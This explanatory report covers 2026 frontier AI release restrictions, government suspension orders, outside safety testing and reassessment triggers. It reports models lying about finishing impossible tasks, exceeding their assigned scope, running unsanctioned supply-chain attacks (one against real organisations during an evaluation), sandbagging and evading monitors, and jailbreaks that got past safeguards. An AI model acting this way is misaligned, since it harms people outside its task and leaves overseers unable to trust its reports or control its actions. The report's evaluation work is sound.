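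A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It is a different model from Mythos Preview and launched at about half the price, though Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as a public version of a model that Anthropic had deemed too disruptive for general use less than three months before. The public got a similar level of capability 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but Fable 5's filters still blocked the hacking skill that had led Anthropic to restrict the earlier model. Because the 63 days separate the announcements of two different models, they don't measure the time from announcement to release for either one.

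### A restricted version beside the public one

Since June, Anthropic has sold each new model of this class in a public version, Fable, and a restricted one, Mythos. The restricted version has become easier to get. Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners. By September, Mythos 5.1 was available to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November, Anthropic invited organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's large business customers can also use the model without joining either programme, through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks fixes.

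OpenAI sells Astra under one name but relaxes the cyber restrictions for vetted organisations in its Daybreak programme, which also received GPT-6 Astra before other customers. Paying customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra when it launched in November, but OpenAI still reserved some high-risk security work for approved defenders, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*.

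Google has also kept its two tiers. It used Argon's limited period to run more safeguard tests, and after the general release it continued to offer Fairwind members a version with looser cyber restrictions, according to Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*. On the day of the general release, Google said it would open Fairwind to hundreds more security partners.

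At all three companies, staged release has turned into a lasting split between a more restricted and a less restricted version of the product. The less restricted version may never become generally available, so a promise to test a model "before general availability" sets no deadline for testing that version. An assessor should ask when the first outside customer received that version and which tests the developer had finished by then.

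### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June, three days after launch, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

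A report by researchers at Amazon, which is a Glasswing partner and sells Claude through its cloud service, triggered the directive. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, if the same standard applied to every developer, essentially halt new releases across the industry.

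Anthropic later tested whether Fable had revealed anything that other models could not. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. The government published no comparable case for the order, which leaves the public record one-sided.

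On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained restricted. Newspaper accounts of a "two-week" or "three-week" ban refer to the same events.

Anthropic made concessions to get the export controls lifted. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often. It also promised government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, computing power for their research, and quick warnings about serious bypasses. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after the company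 agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft scores a bypass on four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added capability. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue over in June, although companies that sell models would be helping to write it.

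The suspension also hurt people it was presumably meant to protect. The National Security Agency, whose analysts had been testing Mythos, reportedly lost access during the dispute. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government over the bans and called the harm to its business "existential". The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need controls on any internal tool that automatically sends requests to a restricted model, because a foreign employee could use the model through it.

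### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Two of its offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, reportedly made the decision because of the same worries about hacking. OpenAI announced the models on 26 June, the same day the government approved the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5.

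Only government-approved partners could use GPT-5.6 at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Quartz (2026) pointed out that this went further than the executive order of 2 June, which asked companies to voluntarily submit powerful models for review. OpenAI complied, but wrote in its announcement that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It called the limited preview the strongest route to a wider release within weeks.

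Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported OpenAI's announcement that all three models would be generally available on 9 July. The wait may have been partly because the government wasn't ready. Hashim cites an Axios report that officials wanted time to finish building their own system for testing models. OpenAI had not rated GPT-5.6 Sol Critical for cybersecurity, the company's highest threshold, so the model's crossing that threshold was not the cause.

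Hashim called the episode the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models. He welcomed the government's action but criticised it for having no defined standard of what makes a model safe to release. "Licensing" is a fair description of the effect. The legal position was weaker, since OpenAI said it had received a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order. But the government had just taken a rival's product off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as binding.

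### Two cancelled models

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. According to Bloomberg, the company said in late September that the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. These are serious failings in a model that acts for its users, because a user who gets a misleading account of the work may not notice that the model went beyond its instructions.

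GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, about seven weeks later. Its release doesn't by itself show that OpenAI fixed the problem, and customers can't compare the two models because they never had 6.1. An assessor should ask OpenAI for both models' results on the tests that led it to hold back 6.1.

Google's decision not to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, announced in September when the model was already late, is harder to interpret. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reported only that the company had moved on to Argon. Google had not released a new flagship since the Gemini 3 series in November 2025, and investors were worried about the delay. An uncompetitive model or a nearly finished successor would explain the cancellation as well as a safety problem would. The cancellation should not count as an example of caution unless Google gives a safety reason.

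### Does holding a model back help?

The best argument for restricting a model like Mythos Preview is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, by Anthropic's count. Willison, an independent software developer who was not a partner, thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

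A discovered flaw is still dangerous until somebody repairs it, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. The number of flaws fixed would therefore be a better measure of success than the number found. The head start was also shorter than Anthropic had expected. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class in six to twelve months. OpenAI claimed 24 days later that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits. It released Sol to the public with safeguards on 9 July, 93 days after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Three months is still valuable when the partners maintain software that millions of others depend on, because one repair can protect all of them.

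A limited release also gives testers time and lets a developer see how its safeguards affect real work. OpenAI wanted to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview whether legitimate users could still do their jobs. But a small group of approved partners doesn't represent the public. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations test its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Within three days of launch, the US government was acting on a bypass found by Amazon. Anthropic described the bypass as minor, which suggests that the earlier testing was useful but not exhaustive.

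Restricting a release also concentrates access among a few organisations. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but in June about 200 had Mythos Preview. Anthropic can reply that it chose partners whose software matters to many others and has since opened more routes to access. This is a good answer to the complaint that too few people benefit, but a weaker one to a capable defender who has been left out, because the developer, sometimes with the government, still chooses who gets access.

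Some critics suspect that warnings about a model's danger are marketing. The Batch noted that sceptics saw Anthropic's emphasis on safety as an effort to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology, although the newsletter itself considered the split between Mythos and Fable reasonable. The economist Robert Shiller similarly observed of the industry that publicity about a dangerously powerful model may help to sell it. But a company could benefit from such publicity even if the danger is real, and it loses sales by withholding a model. Marketing is also a poor explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI had to admit that the model did not reliably keep to its instructions.

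The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't check the developer's claims. Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It also let outside groups test the model. Both steps help, but Anthropic chose the testers, and nobody else could repeat their work. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has little more than OpenAI's brief explanation. Developers could largely meet this objection without releasing the models by letting independent evaluators test them in confidence and publish their conclusions.

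### Who can stop a release

Developers have the most control over a model before launch. OpenAI and Google each cancelled a flagship model, and Anthropic withheld one, though no published rule required them to. Developers can also decide to go ahead with a release. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical but released it on the grounds that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

The US government can delay a launch or withdraw a model already on sale, and in June it did both within two weeks. It used an existing export law against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI. The suspension of Fable 5 ended through negotiation, and neither company had a published safety standard it could show it had met. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

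This power worked on Fable 5 because Anthropic and its cloud partners run the model on their own servers and could switch it off. No order could have recalled a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Other governments had no comparable role in these cases, even though the order against Fable 5 was aimed at their citizens.

Outside evaluators could influence the release of Fable 5 but could not block it. Researchers from CAISI tested the model's safeguards before and after the new filter was added and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had nonetheless taken the model offline. The suspension was triggered by a report from Amazon's researchers, who also had no authority over the release.

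## Checking what outsiders tested before release

Outside groups tested every model discussed in this section before its release, but the version they tested often differed slightly from the one customers received. In the best-documented case, a British government institute broke the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and then could not check the repaired version.

### What to ask

When a developer says that outsiders tested its model, an assessor should find out:

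- who did the testing
- which checkpoint they received
- how many days they had
- what access they had, including whether safeguards were off and whether they could see the model's reasoning and the company's internal documents
- whether they tested the final configuration
- who controlled what they published, and when
- whether their result could have changed the decision to release

Testers' access should match the purpose of the test. Safeguards should be reduced when testers are measuring the model's capability, and in their final configuration when testers are measuring the safeguards. Testers who can read the model's reasoning have a better chance of telling whether it failed a task deliberately. Internal documents help them assess what they can't learn from testing the model, such as how the company monitors its own staff's use of it.

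The number of days spent testing means little unless the computing budget is also known. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On five of these, in software, mathematics and medicine, it allowed between ten and a thousand times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as published tests usually do. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. A low score from a hurried test, or from one with a small token budget, may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

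Who controls publication matters because a developer's summary can differ from the tester's own account. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. One correction updated the summary of Eleos AI Research's findings on the model's possible welfare to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Readers on the first day could not have known that the summary was out of date.

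### The outside tests of GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published the same day, names five outside organisations that tested the model and describes their tests. Nearly 200 early-access partners also gave feedback on real use, which is useful to a developer but isn't a safety evaluation.

| Tester | Subject | Version tested | Dates given |
|---|---|---|---|
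| SecureBio | Biology | Two pre-release checkpoints, with biology filters off | 2–9 April |
| CAISI | Biology and cyber | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with fewer refusals | None |
| UK AISI | Cyber capability | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with fewer refusals | None |
| UK AISI | Cyber safeguards | A version before the final safeguard updates, then one with a configuration fault | None |
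| Irregular | Cyber capability | Not specified | None |
| Apollo Research | Scheming and sabotage | A "representative checkpoint of the final model" | None |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, had eight days to test the model, ending two weeks before its release. It is the only tester for which OpenAI gives testing dates.

Complaints about short testing periods at OpenAI began before GPT-5.5. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that some testers of its o3 model were getting less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable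 answer for tests that a company repeats on each new model, but a weaker one for discoveries that depend on people having time to explore. A year later SecureBio had eight days, which suggests that short periods had become normal, although one tester's dates can't establish that for the rest.

OpenAI does not define "representative", so a checkpoint described that way may not be the one released. SecureBio tested checkpoints that differed slightly from the deployed model, and planned to rerun its tests on the deployed version and report any differences that mattered. That is a good way to use early access, but an assessor should look for the follow-up before relying on the original result.

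The outsiders' capability results are informative despite these gaps. SecureBio found that the later checkpoint beat all the expert human scores on tests of biology knowledge. CAISI found no broad increase in how much the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 without refusals. These findings can both be right, because answering difficult questions and helping an expert with a dangerous project are different abilities. SecureBio's results on longer practical tasks were less clear, partly because the model often refused one of them. Turning off the external filters had not removed the refusals trained into the model.

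GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% on AISI's expert-level cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts allowed per task. This was the highest score of any model AISI had tested, but the lead over GPT-5.4, which scored 71.4%, was uncertain because the margins of error were about 13 and 20 points. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of its 11 long attack scenarios, two more than GPT-5.4. CAISI's experts noticed only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex. All three results fit OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical.

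Apollo's test found a problem that a capability score would not show. When given an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo did not find a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming. But in 22.1% of samples the model expressed suspicion that its alignment was being tested, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4, which makes good behaviour in such tests less reassuring.

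Mowshowitz read the whole card and called its tests "pretty thin". He doubted that they would detect a new dangerous capability or alignment problem, so he relied instead on his general impression of the model, which he found reassuring enough. He proposed that every developer run all the tests that any of them runs. This would make results easier to compare, but the tests could still be run on the wrong version.

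### The safeguard break

AISI also attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The jailbreak produced prohibited answers to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. It took six hours of expert work to develop.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The new version AISI received to check had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final set-up worked before OpenAI released the model.

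OpenAI also commissioned separate outside campaigns in which experts tried to break the cyber safeguards. It reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. Unlike AISI's test, these results apply to the configuration that launched. But OpenAI doesn't name the experts, give the number of jailbreaks or say whether AISI's attack was among them. Blocking known attacks also doesn't show how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new one, which an assessor would like to know.

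AISI's jailbreak doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 was dangerous on release day. OpenAI also monitors accounts for patterns of suspicious use and can restrict or ban customers, so a jailbreak that works once may not work for long. The repairs may also have been excellent. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Hashim accepted both points but objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. He also noted that companies have no obligation to listen to their outside testers.

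That objection is hard to answer, because the missing check was probably small. Developing the attack had taken six hours, so retrying it on a correctly configured version should have taken days at most. A search for new attacks would have taken longer. OpenAI gives no reason in the card for releasing the model before either had happened. The company's own safety advisory group had received an internal version of the safeguards report and found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and OpenAI treated that finding as sufficient for release.

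The result could therefore change the product, and did, but AISI had no power to delay the launch. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the break, which outsiders might not otherwise have heard about. An assessor should record that AISI defeated an earlier configuration and did not verify the final one, because "Tested by the UK AI Security Institute" would be true but omit the most important information.

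OpenAI added safeguards when GPT-5.5 reached the API the day after launch, so there were at least two configurations to test. Any reference to "the final configuration" of GPT-5.5 therefore needs a date.

OpenAI described its safeguard testing for its next flagship, GPT-5.6, as more intensive than for any earlier release. It searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using computing time equivalent to over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. This is a serious effort, and continuous automated attacks can find weaknesses that a short human campaign misses. But OpenAI did this testing itself, so it can't replace an outside check of the configuration that customers get.

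### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Outsiders tested two different models called Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first published results, for the weaker model, in April. The main test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

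AISI later received a newer checkpoint and published its test results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before.

| Simulated attack | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 in OpenAI's card, 3 of 10 in AISI's later post |
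| Cooling Tower | Not solved | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. Even if the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as three against six would arise by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The two figures for GPT-5.5 could also differ because of chance, a different checkpoint or different settings. AISI doesn't explain the change in its post.

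Results beyond The Last Ones also suggest that the newer Mythos checkpoint was stronger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which the earlier version was very close to GPT-5.5. The later version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that some people who dismissed Mythos as no better than GPT-5.5 had been looking at results for the early version.

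Epoch AI and The Decoder both report that the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had the stronger version, so for a while the best-known outside test understated the capabilities of the model that organisations were using. Judging by the order of posts on its blog, AISI published the first results between 7 and 20 April and the second between 5 and 21 May, so the public had only the weaker figures for between two and six weeks. AISI did nothing wrong by publishing promptly, and it updated its results when it could. It rightly concluded that a later checkpoint of the same model can change an estimate of frontier capabilities as much as a new release can.

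Neither checkpoint's result measures how the model would do against a well-defended company. AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The earlier checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, so the test did not establish how well it could attack the equipment itself.

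Anthropic's card lists the fields that outsiders tested: cyber, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its general account of outside testing, the company says it considered the results in its overall assessment of risk. It gives no example of a finding that changed the assessment, so a reader can't judge how much influence the results had.

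### GPT-6 Astra and the late report

AISI published its own report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. By then OpenAI had also released two cheaper models from the same family. AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach a target through software it depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

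*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous cyber content, switched off. Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In OpenAI's own decoy test, by contrast, Sol had attacked the decoys in more than half of tests and Astra in none. Both results may be accurate, because the temptations were different. OpenAI's test alone would have suggested that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its task, but AISI showed that this was not true in general. This is the best example in the 2026 record of outside testing finding something the developer's own tests had missed.

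The 29.2% figure does not apply directly to the product on sale. OpenAI's classifiers might have interrupted some of the attacks, and a simulation written to offer an opportunity for misconduct will produce more of it than ordinary work does. The result with classifiers off could be the more relevant one for the risk inside OpenAI, where staff and agents may work under different controls.

AISI published its own account 25 days after the release, but some of the outside findings were public earlier. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* covered the release and already described independent tests that had revealed breaches of scope and gaps in monitoring. OpenAI could therefore weigh at least some of this evidence before launch, but customers deciding whether to use Astra on their own systems had to wait for AISI's account to get the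 institute's full explanation.

Low scores from outside tests of Astra deserve less trust than high ones because, unless it cheats, a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without detection when its researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, though this adversarial experiment doesn't show that Astra does so of its own accord. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so an outside evaluator now has to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

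Deep access also creates problems for the tester. AISI deliberately evaluates models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later identified Mythos 5 as the model that had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, and on 1 October it described security changes it had made to its evaluations. Developers may now ask what protections an evaluator has before handing over a model without safeguards. That would be a fair request, as long as they don't use it as an excuse to give outsiders only the version with every filter on.

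### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

Outside evaluators reached different conclusions about GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the summary of its system card on thezvi, OpenAI's own biology tests showed slight regressions at one level of difficulty and small progress at a higher one. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions, and two leading experts thought the model was weak overall at coming up with threats. In cybersecurity, AISI placed it at the frontier, while Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

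Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the biology tests and held back, deliberately or not. He points to possible signs of this in its answers to SecureBio and in some of AISI's work. OpenAI also reported more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, which makes this plausible. But different tasks, budgets or checkpoints could produce the same disagreement, and Mowshowitz presents his explanation as the best fit to the data, not as a finding. An assessor should ask each evaluator exactly which model version and settings it used before choosing between these explanations. Averaging the results would hide the disagreement, and picking the most favourable one would be worse.

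OpenAI changed both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after noticing that the models had become easier to jailbreak. Any outside safeguard test before that change was run on models with different refusal boundaries. The assessor therefore needs to know when the model or its safeguards last changed and when outside testing ended. If the change came later, someone has to show that the test results still apply.

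OpenAI also edited the card itself on launch day. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had first described AI self-improvement as something that was coming, and then as something that might happen someday. The edit doesn't affect any outside tester's results, but it is a reason to save a copy of a card on the day of release.

AISI and METR both tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Because the two products differ only in their safeguards, a test of what the model can do without safeguards applies to both, while a test of the safeguards applies only to the product tested. If an evaluator failed to break Fable's strong cyber filters, Mythos's looser filters might still be broken, and an attack that works on Mythos may fail on Fable. METR's work on Mythos 5.2 is therefore good evidence of how far the shared model can act alone, but no evidence of whether Fable's filters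 hold. Readers can interpret a citation of an outside test of "the 5.2 model" only if it names the product, the filters and the purpose of the test.

### CAISI's forty assessments

By May 2026 CAISI had early-access agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 assessments. Tom's Hardware describes the agreements as covering every major American frontier developer, but Meta was not among the five.

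The first two partnerships date from 2024, when the centre was called the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to match the priorities of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directs the centre to lead assessments relevant to national security. This focus explains why CAISI's result for GPT-5.5 was about the model's help to experts in security scenarios. A CAISI assessment may therefore not cover other public concerns, such as whether the model deceives its users.

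The count of 40 assessments can't be turned into a share of releases. It includes unreleased models, but the Commerce Department did not say how many, so some of the assessments may have come after release. One model can also account for several assessments. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 in both biology and cybersecurity, and it's unclear from the published total whether that would count as one assessment or two. The centre also studies models from developers outside the five agreements, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which it evaluated jointly with AISI.

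The total leaves almost all the questions at the start of this section unanswered. Readers can't learn from it which models and checkpoints were tested, when, or under what access conditions, or how many assessments found a serious problem or led a developer to change or delay a release. An agreement to provide access also doesn't commit a developer to providing the final configuration. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 describes CAISI's findings in two short passages. These are more useful to an assessor than the total because they at least specify the versions tested and the models used for comparison.

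CAISI is independent of the developers but not of the government. Its parent department pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. This does not show that politics has affected a test result, but it makes publication more important. Because CAISI has no permanent legal standing, the easiest way for it to demonstrate its independence is to let outsiders read its findings.

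## Deciding whether a revised model needs a new assessment

A revised model needs a new full assessment if changes since the last assessment could have altered what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The version number isn't enough to decide this. GPT-6.2 Astra was a point release, but it crossed one of OpenAI's risk thresholds and was worse than GPT-6 Astra in several other respects.

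### Six possible triggers

A trigger is a change that requires a developer to assess a model again. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features that company policies share, with examples including testing before deployment, during training and after deployment. A rule for revised models also has to specify how much change triggers a new assessment.

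An increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to express as a number. Effective compute also accounts for better methods, so a model trained with a more efficient algorithm counts as having used more compute. This trigger catches big new training runs, and developers can predict it early enough to book testers. It misses gains that need no training, such as when OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two memory settings. Outsiders also can't check whether a model has met the trigger unless the developer publishes its compute figures.

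Reassessing a model after a set time catches small changes that have built up, as well as changes in the world around a model that stays the same. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that safeguards may need updating even if a model's capabilities are constant, because attackers find new methods and other people build better software around the model. But a time limit is slow: at its average of 57 days between flagships, OpenAI would release three new ones before a six-month limit required a new assessment.

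A jump on quick tests, meaning cheap automated benchmarks, is the only one of the six triggers that depends on measuring the model itself. It catches a gain in ability whatever the cause, provided the tests cover that ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of about five points over GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index would probably have set it off. A test can't show a jump once a model has reached the maximum score, as GPT-6 Astra did with 100% on ExploitBench. Capability benchmarks also won't show that a model has become less honest about its work.

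New tools or greater autonomy can make the same weights more dangerous. OpenAI has treated products that add them as worth assessing in their own right. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists Operator, an agent that used a web browser, and deep research, which carried out long searches alone, among the releases for which the company had published risk findings. Using a product launch as the trigger for a new assessment works well when a new tool arrives as a product. It is less likely to catch a gradual loosening of supervision, such as Anthropic's staff checking on Mythos Preview less often than on earlier models, because that involves no launch.

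Changes to a model's safeguards call for retesting the safeguards, but usually not the underlying capabilities. The repairs to GPT-5.5 after AISI broke its cyber protections are a clear example. Retesting only when safeguards change would miss cases where the safeguards stay the same but the model gets better at evading them.

Wider access exposes an unchanged model to more people, some of whom will attack it. Fable 5 had gone through thousands of hours of safeguard testing, but the US government acted on a bypass three days after the public release. A developer should therefore assess a model again before expanding access from selected partners to everyone. This reason for reassessment doesn't apply to a model that is already public.

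Each trigger misses some changes that another detects, so a sensible policy requires reassessment when any one of them is met. The trigger also indicates which tests to repeat; a new filter on an old model, for example, doesn't require another month of biology trials.

### Small updates add up

Whether an update meets a numerical trigger depends on the starting point for the measurement. Suppose a developer requires a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, and then updates a model four times, raising effective compute by half each time.

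| Update | Compared with the last release | Compared with the last full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Second | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| Third | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Fourth | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |

Measured from the last full assessment, the fourth update sets off the trigger. Measured from the last release, no update ever does, however many the developer ships. In general:

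updates needed = ln(trigger) ÷ ln(growth per update), rounded up

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the trigger is a fourfold increase and growth is 1.5 times per update, the result is 3.4, so the fourth update reaches the trigger. If growth is 1.2 times per update, the eighth update reaches it.

A time limit helps when updates are small or infrequent. If each update multiplied compute by 1.5, the fourth would take it past the fourfold trigger. With 57 days between updates, that would happen on day 228, so a six-month limit would apply first, at around day 182. With 42 days between updates, it would happen on day 168, before the time limit. If each update increased compute by only a fifth, with 57 days between updates, compute would take 456 days to reach fourfold, and the time limit would be the only protection for most of that period.

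The same thing happens with test scores. At the pace described earlier, a company at the frontier gains about two points per flagship on Epoch AI's index, while the uncertainty around a single model's score can be about seven points wide. A rule that requires a clear jump between consecutive releases would rarely trigger a new assessment, even though the gains over four releases would add up to nearly nine points.

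Safeguards can also weaken in small steps. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests on OpenAI's set of jailbreaks. If the company tolerated a fall of up to three percentage points from one release to the next, four updates in a row could each lose two points without breaking the rule. Refusals would then fall to 83.5%, and the share of requests getting past the model would almost double, from 8.5% to 16.5%.

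An assessor should therefore ask which version last had a full assessment, and when. If the developer counts a quick check as an assessment, the baseline moves forward with each release and the problem returns.

### What the developers commit to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of further training and related improvements. Anthropic counted from the last comprehensively assessed model, which is the right baseline for catching small updates. The six-month limit partly made up for what compute didn't measure.

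In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3, which centres on published risk reports and safety roadmaps. A report that considers the company's models together can account for accumulated change better than a series of comparisons between consecutive releases. But it can go out of date quickly, as the February report did when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview that month.

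Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A revision that might move a model from High to Critical therefore needs testing during training, because an assessment just before launch would come too late.

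The day after it launched GPT-6.2, OpenAI described its review stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another before release to customers. At each stage, the company considers whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. This is better than a compute trigger in one respect, because even small revisions must be reviewed. But a review may involve much less than a full assessment. OpenAI says its senior safety group "may" examine the decisions, so outsiders can't tell which revisions it examines. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

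A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written partly to meet legal duties and also covers models that only staff use. It defines systemic risk to include severe harm from developing, storing or using OpenAI's most advanced models, as well as from deploying them. According to a secondhand account, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it requires updates if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. Those triggers are sensible, but OpenAI decides how much change is material. OpenAI also reviews the framework itself at least once every 12 months. At its 2026 pace, it would release about six flagships in that time.

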